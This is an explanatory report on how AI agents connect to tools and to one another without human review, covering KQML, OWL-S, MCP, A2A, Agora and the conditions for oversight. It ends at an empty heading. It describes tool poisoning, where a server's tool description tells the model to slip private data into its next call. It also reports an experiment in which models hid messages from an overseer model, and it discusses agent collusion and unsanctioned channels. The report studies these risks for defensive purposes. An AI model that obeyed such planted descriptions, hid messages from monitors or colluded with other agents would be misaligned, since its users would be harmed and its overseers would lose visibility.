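# Automatic Composition of AI Components and Coordination among AI Agents without Human Oversight

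## Why connecting AI components used to need people, and what changed

In automatic composition, software connects other software components without a programmer writing the connection. A component is anything that other software can call, such as an AI model, a database, a currency converter or an agent. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Composing two components means making the output of one the input of the other. For decades people did this by hand, because computers could exchange messages but had no general way to interpret unfamiliar ones. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, and agents built on them can now find a service, connect to it and divide work with other agents without human supervision.

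### What integration code does

Arranging a trip to a conference can involve a calendar that holds the traveller's free days, an airline that sells the seats and a payment service that charges the card. *OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004), a proposal for describing web services to machines, used this task to show how much people then had to do themselves. The user had to choose the services, specify by hand how they fitted together, and make sure that somebody wrote the integration code, the software through which the services shared information.

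This code converts data from the format one service uses to the format another needs. The calendar might give a departure as a date and time with a time-zone offset, while the airline needs a local date and a three-letter airport code. The payment service might require the fare in whole cents, so a programmer who enters 240 euros as 240 instead of 24000 charges the traveller 2.40 euros. The code also sets the order of the steps, so that it finds free days before looking for flights, holds a seat before charging the card, and issues the ticket only once the charge has cleared. Finally, it must handle failures. The bank may refuse the card while the airline is still holding the seat, or the fare may rise between the search and the purchase. If the payment service fails to answer, the code must find out whether the charge went through before trying again, so that the traveller isn't charged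 twice.

For one trip and three services, this work takes an afternoon, or perhaps a week, but it grows quickly as models and tools are added. If each of M models needs its own code to connect to each of T tools, people have to write M × T connections. If all the models and tools follow one standard, each needs only one connector, for a total of M + T. With 20 models and 50 tools, the standard reduces the number of connections from 1,000 to 70, and adding another tool takes one new connection instead of 20.

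This is the usual argument for shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of standards because it leaves out the work of getting seventy owners to agree, which is where the earlier attempts failed. Also, a connector that lets a model reach the airline doesn't ensure that the model holds the seat before it charges the card.

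### Two attempts at a shared vocabulary

In the early 1990s, researchers wanted programs to put questions to one another much as people do. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), developed in a programme backed by the US defence research agency ARPA, was a protocol for doing this. A protocol is a fixed set of rules for the form and order of messages, and often covers error handling and synchronisation as well (*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, 2026). In *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994) gave the example of a program requesting the price of an IBM share. Its message opens with "ask-one", which marks it as a question with a single answer. The rest of the message contains the question itself, the name of the receiving server, the language of the question, and a field with the entry NYSE-TICKS.

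KQML software could deliver that message without interpreting the question. It could also find an agent to answer it, because special agents called facilitators kept a register of which agents could handle which requests and passed questions along. So a form of automatic discovery already existed in prototypes thirty years ago. The weak point was the last field, NYSE-TICKS, which names an ontology. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the concepts of a domain and the relations among them, and both agents had to have the same one before the conversation began. Finin and colleagues wrote that agents need a shared ontology as well as a common or translatable language, and they expected there to be many ontologies rather than one for everybody.

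In 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents ratified FIPA-ACL, the successor to KQML. It defined the message types more precisely by tying each one to the agents' beliefs and intentions, with conditions that had to hold before and after the message. It did much less to define the meaning of the content. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that the ontology field was still only a label, and that two agents with different vocabularies had no mechanism for reconciling them. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes FIPA-ACL's limited uptake, mostly in academic and defence projects, partly to the complexity of managing ontologies.

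OWL-S, which Martin and colleagues submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2004, moved the formal vocabulary from the conversation to a description that each service would publish about itself. The description had a profile (what the service does), a process model (how to interact with it, step by step) and a grounding (message formats and other access details). The profile listed inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. For a shop, a valid credit card is a precondition, the card number and expiry date are inputs, a receipt is the output, and a charged card is the effect. With enough such descriptions, a program could in principle work backwards from a goal. It would find a service whose effect is a booked seat, treat that service's preconditions as new goals, and continue until the traveller already met the remaining preconditions.

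OWL-S descriptions would have completely solved the integration problem if people had written them, and written them correctly. Martin and colleagues themselves noted that OWL-S did not require a service's profile to match its process model. They imagined a service whose profile described a travel agent but whose process model described a bookseller. Software would select it for trips and then be asked for book titles and ISBNs.

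Few people wrote such descriptions. For *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing ran a specialised search engine at intervals through 2007 and into early 2008 to count the public descriptions in OWL-S and three rival formats. They found 1,439, but only about 65 were outside the test collections researchers had built for their own experiments. The search covered the public web and one archive of scientific papers, so companies may have had more in private use, though Klusch and Zhing had no evidence either way. The 65 or so services were spread across travel, finance, education and sport, which left far too few for a program to plan a journey.

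Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, attribute there being so few to the difficulty of agreeing on large ontologies and the high cost of annotating data with them. They also lay much of the blame on the agents of the period, which could not reason well enough to build anything valuable on top of the descriptions. Providers therefore had to annotate their data up front, while the benefit depended on more capable agents that did not yet exist. Xuan Shi, writing on a W3C mailing list, argued that the scheme was also circular. Its designers assumed that service providers would never agree on common interfaces, so they asked each provider to tie its definitions to a common ontology, which would itself require providers to agree.

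### What language models changed

Language models are trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, including programmers' explanations of their software. The owner of a service can therefore describe it in plain prose or rely on its existing documentation. Given a description of a tool that searches for flights and needs an origin, a destination and a date, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in the values. Other software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses the next step. OpenAI standardised this for its own models in June 2023 as function calling.

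The same loop can repair mismatches. Suppose the airline's system rejects a request with the message that dates must begin with the year. Conventional integration code fails here unless a programmer foresaw the case. A language model can read the error message, rewrite the date and try again, much as a programmer would have done, but while the system is running.

Petrova and colleagues describe the change as a migration of meaning. Designers put interpretation into the platform on which the agents ran in the 1990s, into annotations on the data in the 2000s, and now into the model. Their paper is a narrative survey, and its thesis is an interpretation of history, without an experiment comparing an OWL-S planner with a language model on the same task. Their account of why the shared vocabulary stopped being a precondition is convincing.

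The vocabulary problem remains. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois or Springfield, Massachusetts, but a software agent can receive the instruction in a valid format and pick one without asking. The paper examines 18 current protocols and finds that most handle delivery and format increasingly well but give little support for asking what the other side meant or checking that both sides understood the same thing. This is left to the model and the instructions its developers wrote. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the result as a trade in which developers gave up the predictability of formal messages for behaviour that is flexible and sometimes surprising, since the same prompt can produce different responses.

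So the typical failure is different now. An OWL-S planner stopped when it lacked a definition, whereas a language model usually continues with its best guess, which is often right. A less obvious change is that people no longer review the connection before it runs. The programmer who wrote the integration code for the conference trip had to read the documentation on both sides and decide what should happen when the bank refused the card. That was a review, though nobody would have called it oversight. When a model makes the connection at the moment of use, it runs without that review, and anyone who wants to check what happens must do so while the system is running or afterwards.

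### Channels and the conditions of oversight

Several agents working together need some division of labour. An orchestrator is a program or agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. For the conference trip, it might give the flights to one agent and the hotel to another. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another. They can do this by exchanging messages or just by watching what the others do, as two shopkeepers can match prices without speaking.

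A channel is any medium through which agents pass information. It is sanctioned if the operator, the person or firm running the system, provided it for that purpose. A sanctioned channel can contain an unsanctioned one. For example, agents may have a shared folder for finished itineraries. If they start leaving one another notes in the file names, the file names become an unsanctioned channel, and an operator who checks only the itineraries will miss it.

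Human oversight is a person's ability to see what a system is doing, understand it and stop it in time. It requires three conditions, each of which can fail while the other two hold. First, the interactions between agents must be visible, which means they leave a trace that someone can inspect, even when they happen on channels the operator never planned. Second, they must be intelligible, so that the person inspecting them can work out what they mean and what they are for. Third, they must be slow enough for a person who understands the problem to step in before the harm is done. For example, if a payment goes out on Saturday and nobody opens the log until Monday, the log can be complete and readable, but it is too late to stop the payment.

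A log in plain English can also be hard to interpret correctly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which one language model had to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text while an overseer model checked for it. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The experimenters had asked for the concealment, so the result doesn't show whether agents would do this unprompted. The models are also old. The rise in success from weaker to stronger models is more worrying, because it suggests that oversight does not automatically get easier as all the models, including the overseer, improve.

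### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together to achieve it. In a simulated driving experiment, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model to pull right for emergency vehicles and another to pull left. Untrained versions of the model failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting conventions, the failure rate doesn't indicate how often this would happen on real roads. But the experiment shows that two drivers can each follow their own rules competently, share the goal of letting an ambulance through, and still block it.

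In conflict, the agents' goals differ but partly overlap, and they end up with one outcome even though another would make some of them better off and none worse off. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. If every assistant does this, nobody can find a table, and all the diners would have been better off with one booking each. There is experimental evidence of the same pattern. In a 2024 test called GovSim, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

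Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when other people are entitled to have them act independently. In Germany, filling stations that faced competitors earned higher margins at drivers' expense after adopting automatic pricing software, apparently because the programs had learned not to undercut one another. Hammond and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of collusion because it is hard to say in what sense a pricing program intends anything.

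They name seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries (some agents know things others do not), network effects (a small change spreads through the whole group), selection pressures (training or competition favours bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics (such as feedback loops), commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only in the group), and multi-agent security (connecting many agents creates new openings for attack).

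Of the three failures, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they warn that more capable agents may worsen conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want.

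## The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent: connection through shared standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the common way for language models to connect to external tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) similarly connects agents to each other, so one agent can hand work to another built by a different company. Under both standards, the owner of a tool or agent publishes a description of it, partly in ordinary prose, which a model reads when using it.

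### How a model uses a tool it has never met

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a flight search or a company database. In an application such as a chat assistant, the model only reads and writes text, and a component called the MCP client passes messages between the model and the server.

Until July 2026, every connection began with the client and server exchanging their protocol versions and supported features. The version released that month dropped this step, according to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Each request now includes the client's protocol version and features, and a client can send an optional discovery request to get a server's features in advance. Any copy of a server can therefore answer any request, which makes large services easier to run.

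The maintainers set out the remaining steps in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). First the client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each. The input schema is a formal statement of the values the tool needs and their types. A mock entry for a flight search might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
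  "description": "Find flights on a given day. Fares are in euro cents.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to":   { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Year first" }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date"]
  }
}
```

The client puts this entry in front of the model, along with the entries for other tools and the user's request. Suppose the user lives in Vienna and has to be in Lisbon by the evening of 3 November. The model compares the request with the descriptions, picks the flight search and fills in the values. The client sends them to the server as a call, shown here without the routine metadata:

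```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_flights",
    "arguments": { "from": "Vienna", "to": "Lisbon", "date": "2026-11-03" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the search and returns text, such as "Departs 09:40, arrives 12:15, fare 18900". The client adds this text to the model's input, and the model generates a reply telling the user that there is a morning flight for 189 euros. The fare is correct only because the model used the sentence about cents. A server can also publish a schema for its results, but in the maintainers' weather example the unit, Celsius, again appears only in a prose description.

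Errors that the model can repair, such as a wrongly written date, come back in the ordinary result, and the client should pass them to the model. Requests for a tool that doesn't exist produce a different kind of error, which the maintainers think a model is less likely to fix.

Some jobs take several calls, and MCP keeps no state between them. For example, a server that opens a shopping basket returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into the next call. In hand-written integration code, a variable would hold that identifier. The maintainers report that this works better than hiding the information in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. However, the next step also depends on the model copying the identifier correctly.

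### How one agent hands work to another

A2A is meant for long tasks such as finding hotel rooms for forty conference guests, which might take an agent a day, with questions along the way. A flight search, by comparison, takes one call and a few seconds. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how the current version handles these longer tasks.

An agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed path on its owner's web domain. The card gives the agent's name, a description, its skills, the addresses where others can reach it, and how they must prove who they are. Each skill can come with sample requests. Other agents read these samples when deciding whether to send work, so Ghumare considers them closer to product copy than to documentation. The fixed path helps only an agent that already knows which company it wants. Other agents need a registry or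 an address that somebody has put in their configuration.

The requesting agent then sends a message. The other agent may answer at once, or it may open a task, which has an identifier, a history and a state. In the hotel example, the task starts as "submitted" and changes to "working" when the hotel's agent begins. If that agent needs to know whether the guests want breakfast, it changes the state to "input required" and waits. "Authentication required" is a similar pause for a login. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and a further message to a finished task produces an error. (A ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder.)

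By default, the requesting agent's call stays open until the task ends or pauses. This works for a task that takes five seconds, but a twenty-minute one may exceed a network time limit. For longer tasks, the requesting agent can check the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or disconnect after giving the other agent an address to send them to. A task can then run overnight without anyone monitoring either agent.

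A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The requesting agent sees the card, the state of the task and the results, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. This suits companies, because few would open their internal systems to a stranger's agent. But it limits oversight, because each operator can log only its own side of the work. If the hotel's agent passes part of the job to a third agent, the traveller's operator may have no record of it.

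### What the standards leave to interpretation

Yuan and colleagues, who gave the example of the flight to Springfield, divide agent communication into three layers. The communication layer delivers the message intact. The syntactic layer sets its format, so that the receiver can distinguish a tool's name from the values the tool needs. The semantic layer is meant to ensure that both sides interpret the message the same way, but it is weak in MCP and A2A. Developers often make up for this weakness with their own prompts and code, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a hidden maintenance burden. Two developers can also resolve the same ambiguity differently without finding out.

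*A 48-Dollar Refund Became 4,800 Dollars* (ITmedia, 2026) reports an invented case of this kind that Angie Jones, a vice president at the Agentic AI Foundation, presented to a Tokyo audience in September 2026. A customer-support agent refunds 4,800 dollars for an order that cost 48. The order record correctly gives the amount as 4,800 cents, but the model drops the unit when it writes the tool call, and the payment tool reads the number as dollars. Every message is correctly formatted, so a syntax check would let the refund through. When Jones asked who was to blame, most of the audience chose the team that ran the agent. She replied that the model had made the error, but that the team was accountable for it.

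The owner of the payment tool could have prevented this mistake by calling the field "amount_in_cents" or by setting a maximum in the schema. Such precautions put a little of the meaning back into the formal description, one field at a time, whereas the ontology builders tried to describe whole domains at once.

The July 2026 version of MCP also adds some support for clarification. A tool can stop mid-call and request something it lacks, such as a confirmation or a missing value. The client gets the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. This helps with Springfield only if whoever wrote the flight tool thought to make it request which Springfield the traveller means. Sending a call twice also brings back the risk of charging the traveller's card twice. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency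 (NSA) that MCP doesn't directly enforce protection against this, so whoever writes the server has to provide it.

### Who runs the standards, and how widely people use them

MCP spread beyond Anthropic within a few months. OpenAI adopted it across its products in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed soon after, according to the contact-centre company Avaya. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the newly founded Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source software that competing companies share. A group of Core Maintainers decides which proposals go into each new version of the protocol.

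A2A took a similar route. Google launched it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, as the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) announced. The foundation had 247 member organisations by then, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

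This time the owners did agree, even though many of them are direct competitors. One likely reason is that they had much less to agree on. A company that adopts MCP accepts a message format and a few fields, but can describe its tools in whatever words it likes.

The maintainers of MCP count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Actual calls are better evidence of use. *A Certificate for Knowledge of MCP* (ITmedia, 2026) reports the foundation's figure that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January, but without the January number. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, says in the MCP announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its interactive queries each month.

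The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of organisations supporting A2A grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year. An organisation can support a standard without using it much, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks that agents have handed to one another. However, the Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its phones' built-in assistant, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way, so users can ask Celia to start a message or a call.

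### Credentials, and the trouble with descriptions

The foundation describes agents that delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", but people still do a good deal beforehand. Somebody has to choose the server or let an application look for one, supply the login for the airline account, and decide whether that login allows the agent to buy tickets or only to look at them. The hardest part is judging whether to trust the server with this access.

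The protocol gives limited help here because authorisation in MCP is optional, as the NSA guidance also notes. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers he found on the public internet in July 2026, and 91.8% lacked OAuth, the usual method for granting a program limited access to an account. Some may have been experiments that nobody relied on, and 41.6% of the 640 servers he confirmed had disappeared within three days. But a client that found one of these servers while it was running could not have detected that it was an experiment or would soon disappear.

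Trust in the server matters more than it would with ordinary software because a model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from information supplied by others. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all reach it as text. A server's owner can therefore write a tool description that tells the model to do something else, such as include private data in its next call, an attack security researchers call tool poisoning. The attack can work even if the tool's code is faultless and the model never uses the tool, because the model reads the description as soon as the client lists the tool. Agent cards also contain prose that models read, so A2A has the same weakness.

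Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and ran an automatic scanner on the source code he could get, which covered 14,353 servers. The scanner flagged at least one security weakness in 15.2% of these servers and a severe one in 11.1%. Most of the severe cases were servers that accept requests over a network without checking who sends them.

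Scanners of this kind raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged only 56% of them real. After he corrected for this, the share of servers with a severe weakness fell to about 7.6%. He did all the checking alone and didn't run the servers to see whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses. The corrected figure is probably somewhat low, because it doesn't account for weaknesses the scanner missed.

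The scanner detected no overt tool poisoning. This is only partly reassuring, because the scanner looked for known patterns in source code and would miss a hostile instruction in unusual words. An earlier study found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). The two studies used different detectors on different sets of servers, so the true rate remains uncertain.

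Kraishan's more important result is that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed silently, meaning their identifiers stayed the same while the description or remote address changed. In 370 cases the address moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these moves were probably ordinary changes of hosting company, and a rewritten description may just be a better one, but a hostile takeover would look the same in the registry. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool now does something else.

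### The maintainers' answer, and approval by the thousand

MCP's maintainers rely heavily on the user for security. Their specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications should show which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and display a tool's inputs before sending them. Displaying the inputs is useful against tool poisoning, because a user who checks them can see private data before it is sent. The maintainers also require clients to distrust a server's annotations (optional labels about how a tool behaves) unless they trust the server. Servers must control access, check what they receive and clean up what they return. In July 2026 the maintainers tightened the login rules so that a client can't reuse credentials from one authorisation service with another.

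In standards of this kind, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason. Having a person who can refuse a call is a "should". Servers have duties marked "must", but an attacker who runs a server will ignore them.

Confirmation works well enough for somebody booking one trip, who approves the airline's server when she adds it and later approves the purchase. At Uber, more than 1,500 agents are active each month and carry out over 60,000 runs a week, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of a talk by two Uber staff. If each run contained one call that needed ten seconds of a person's attention, the approvals would take about 167 hours a week, which is full-time work for four people. Many runs will contain more than one call, and anybody who approves several thousand requests a week will soon stop reading them.

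Uber's staff described a different arrangement, in which a central gateway turns the company's internal services into MCP tools. A language model writes the tools' descriptions, but the owner of each service stays in control. Servers from outside the company go through much stricter review. People thus approve a server once, when it enters the system, and are not involved in the calls that follow.

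The protocols' maintainers are moving in the same direction. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers described a draft extension for sending files, under which the application asks the user before a file is sent. If no user is present, the application follows a policy for the agent instead. In A2A, when a task pauses for input, the question goes back to the requesting agent, which may be able to answer without asking a person.

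A rule written in advance can be better than a tired person clicking "allow". A 100-dollar limit on automatic refunds would have stopped the 4,800-dollar one. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and approval in advance is reliable only if the server stays the same. Kraishan therefore recommends pinning, in which the client keeps the version the user approved. If the client also asks again whenever the description, package or address changes, a person reviews the changes instead of every call. Since two in five of the updated servers changed silently, the user would still be asked regularly, mostly about harmless edits.

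## Agora: agents that negotiate their own protocols

Under Agora, two agents can agree on a message format while they are working together, then write the code that uses it. MCP and A2A instead use formats fixed in advance, which competing companies had to agree on. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora as a meta protocol, a small set of rules for making and sharing other protocols. The paper came out a month before Anthropic released MCP, and the approach is still unusual. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* names ANP as the only other protocol whose message formats can change while the agents are running.

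### Three goals that conflict

Marro and colleagues want communication between agents to be versatile (agents can exchange many kinds of messages), efficient (it needs little computing and network traffic) and portable (people have to do little programming to support it). They call the conflict between these goals the Agent Communication Trilemma.

Existing systems show the conflict. The Open Banking standard is easy to implement because it covers a fixed set of familiar concepts, but agents can use it only for bank data. Formal vocabularies like those OWL-S relied on can describe almost anything, but programmers have to build each one into each agent. Natural language is versatile and takes almost no programming, but it is ambiguous, and each message requires a language model at both ends.

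The trilemma describes existing formats, and Marro and colleagues don't prove that no format could meet all three goals. Their workaround depends on a few kinds of message making up most of the traffic. If agents handle those with ordinary code and everything else in conversation, the average message takes little compute, even though the rare ones still take a lot. Agora therefore offers little to agents whose requests seldom repeat.

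### From conversation to code

In the first demonstration, an agent for a London tour company warns customers when heavy rain is likely on the day of their tour. It runs on Llama 3 405B and gets its forecasts from a weather agent running on GPT-4o. At first it sends its requests as ordinary sentences. The weather agent's model processes the question, looks up the forecast for that date and replies that the day will be rainy, with a temperature of 11 degrees Celsius and 12 mm of rain.

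After several such exchanges, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. It finds none and opens a negotiation, which takes three messages in the published transcript. The tour agent proposes that each request contain a date and location, and that each reply contain the temperature, precipitation and weather condition. The weather agent adds the date format and units, and limits the weather condition to sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. The tour agent accepts and writes out the final version.

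This text is the protocol document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to follow the protocol. Agents refer to it by its hash, a short string that a standard function computes from the text. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so two agents with the same hash can assume that they have the same document, and no central office has to issue numbers. The next request might look like this, with a shortened hash:

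```json
{
  "protocolHash": "9b41...e7",
  "protocolSources": ["address of a stored copy"],
  "body": "{\"location\": \"London, UK\", \"date\": \"2024-09-27\"}"
}
```

An agent that doesn't have the document downloads it from one of the listed sources and checks that the hash matches. It can then reject the protocol, or use its model to read the document and answer each request. Once the requests become frequent, it can use the model once more to write a routine, ordinary code that answers later requests without a model. The tour agent writes a routine for its own side of the exchange. If a routine fails unexpectedly, or a request is a one-off, the agents return to natural language.

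The document specifies the units, which would have prevented Jones's $4,800 refund. But it has gaps that a careful programmer would probably have closed. It has no condition for fog or thunderstorms, and no agreed reply for an unknown place or a date too far ahead to forecast. The location can be any string, so a request about Springfield is as ambiguous as before. A model might notice the ambiguity and ask, but a routine will ask only if its code includes that check.

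Yuan and colleagues nevertheless rate Agora as one of two protocols, among the 18 they scored, that explicitly support clarification, shared context and verification. They based the scores mainly on the protocols' specifications and did not test how well the agents understood one another. Agora's agents do most of their clarifying while they negotiate, so an ambiguity that both agents miss during the negotiation gets into the code.

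### When negotiation pays

Suppose that negotiating a protocol and writing the routines costs K, a natural-language exchange costs c, and an exchange between routines costs r. For n exchanges, the agents pay nc if they keep talking and K + nr if they negotiate first. The two totals are equal when

n = K / (c − r)

and negotiation is cheaper for any larger number of exchanges, provided that r is less than c.

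If K is 30 cents, c is 4 cents and r is 1 cent, the agents break even after 30 / (4 − 1) = 10 exchanges. After 100 exchanges they would have paid 130 cents, compared with 400 cents for conversation alone. In the weather demonstration, negotiation and programming cost 4.3 cents, and an average natural-language exchange cost 2 cents. If the routines cost almost nothing to run, the break-even point is 2.15 exchanges, so the agents save money from the third exchange onward. Cheaper models wouldn't change the break-even point much, because K and c would fall together.

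In practice, the agents don't know how many exchanges are still to come. This resembles the old problem of whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the snow will last. A simple solution is to talk until they reach the break-even number of exchanges and then negotiate, so that they never pay more than twice what they would have paid with perfect foresight. In the illustration, the worst case is roughly that the requests stop just after the negotiation. With 11 exchanges, the agents pay 40 cents for ten conversations, 30 for the negotiation and 1 for the routine, a total of 71 cents. Negotiating at the start would have cost 41 cents.

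### A hundred agents

The second demonstration had 100 agents, of which 85 were assistants that ran errands for imaginary users and 15 were servers that booked hotel rooms, called taxis, took food orders and so on. The agents ran on three models and used two kinds of database. Marro and colleagues generated 1,000 requests and had some assistants send far more of them than others.

After three exchanges with a server about the same type of task, an assistant looked for an existing protocol document, either from the server or in one of three shared databases. If it found nothing suitable, it continued in natural language and started negotiating a protocol after the fifth exchange. A server requested a negotiation after ten natural-language exchanges, regardless of which assistants were involved.

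Each assistant submitted new documents to its assigned database, and after every ten requests one of the databases copied its documents to its neighbours. The first and third databases were connected only through the second, so documents took time to reach all the agents, and some agents wrote similar ones independently. When several documents fitted a task, the sender chose one. Marro and colleagues report that the agents gradually came to use the same documents for common tasks.

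The 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used only natural language, a 4.7-fold difference. Of Agora's cost, 54% went to natural-language messages, 22% to checking whether existing documents were suitable, 17% to writing routines and 6% to negotiation. Negotiation's share was small because negotiations, though expensive, are rare. The share spent on checking documents could rise in a larger network, where agents have more documents to compare.

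Marro and colleagues also describe an "emergent protocol" for food delivery. An assistant orders a meal from a restaurant's agent, which requests a driver from a delivery service, which asks a traffic agent whether the roads are clear. No agent knows about the whole chain. The protocol was only partly spontaneous, because the researchers had connected the agents by hand. They told the taxi server, for instance, where to find the traffic server, but left it to work out what information it needed and how to ask for it.

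The five-fold saving is relative to using a language model for every message, which is an expensive way to handle repetitive traffic. The saving would be smaller, and might disappear, compared with a hand-written connector or an established standard. Many of the tools, including the taxi service, were simulated. Every task took a single round of communication, and none of the agents was hostile. Eight of the 1,000 requests failed because Google's service didn't respond, but Marro and colleagues don't report how many of the other 992 produced a correct result. The demonstration is good evidence that agents can negotiate formats and save money by reusing them, but much weaker evidence that the formats were good.

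An outside comparison, *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to Agora. It ran the same tasks over four protocols, with the same model and prompts. In one test, a coordinator passed 1,000 entries to four workers. The average request took 13.14 seconds with Agora and 9.66 seconds with the fastest protocol, IBM's. In another, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes. After recovery, the agents using Agora found answers at 81% of their earlier rate, compared with 99% for A2A. These tests probably reveal little about negotiation, since the workflows were set in advance and the agents had little reason to invent new formats, but they suggest that Agora was slower and less robust at simply delivering messages.

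### Interfaces made for one use

Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel (2026), in *Liquid Interfaces*, object to keeping a negotiated format because formats go out of date and somebody then has to maintain the software that depends on them. Under their proposal, an interface lasts for one job, and the agents have to negotiate again for the next one, even if they have worked together before.

In the paper's example, a storm closes a port, and a logistics company's agent announces its intent to deliver a container within 200 km of the port at a reasonable cost and speed. A language model scores the other agents' abilities from 0 to 1 and justifies each score. The system can adjust these scores for past performance. Suitable agents, such as those of carriers and warehouses, make offers, some for only part of the job. Once the agents accept a complete plan, they carry it out and report that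 they have finished. A final "dissolve" message then cancels the agreed format and all the permissions attached to it.

This means paying K every time. With the illustrative numbers above, 100 jobs would cost 3,100 cents, compared with 130 under Agora and 400 in plain conversation. That may be worth it for a closed port, where every case is different, but not for a daily weather forecast. Correa de Sá and colleagues accept this and recommend conventional interfaces where the work is stable or has to meet strict time limits.

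They also propose a test for whether the agents understand each other well enough to act. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is high when many interpretations are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. The operator might require the agents to halve their initial entropy within a set number of rounds. If they fail, they try a simpler version of the request or use a small vocabulary agreed in advance. The test's weakness is that entropy measures how undecided the agents are, not whether they are right, so it is zero even when both agents are certain of the wrong Springfield.

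Correa de Sá and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work, so their claims about cost, reliability and auditing remain untested. They argue that audit records would show why the agents acted, because they would include the intent, the negotiated terms and the policies applied. These records would be useful after an accident, but a person couldn't approve the interface beforehand, since it doesn't exist until the job begins.

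The "live interfaces" idea applies similar reasoning to software that connects people. The researcher Sahil has developed it in posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He argues that software today reaches many users by copying one fixed structure. He expects a period in which AI is only moderately creative but very cheap and fast. Software could then generate structure from informal instructions at the moment of use, a process he and his collaborators call autostructuring.

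*Autostructures*, a call for volunteer researchers, gives the example of a writer who invents an "overline" text style. Other people's fonts don't support it, but an AI layer could show them an underline instead. Similarly, one person could use Signal and another WhatsApp while "bridging agents" build a protocol between the two apps on the spot. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) develops this last point, presenting agents as a universal adapter between rival platforms because they can translate between formats and operate a website much as a person would.

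*Autostructures* counts ten prototypes from a volunteer programme in 2025, while Groundless, the group behind the idea, lists eight. Groundless presents them in demonstration videos, which don't measure how reliably the translation preserves meaning. An underline in place of an overline is harmless, but if software rewrote a contract for each party, the two could sign different terms, and a reviewer would have no common text to check.

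### Documents that nobody has to read

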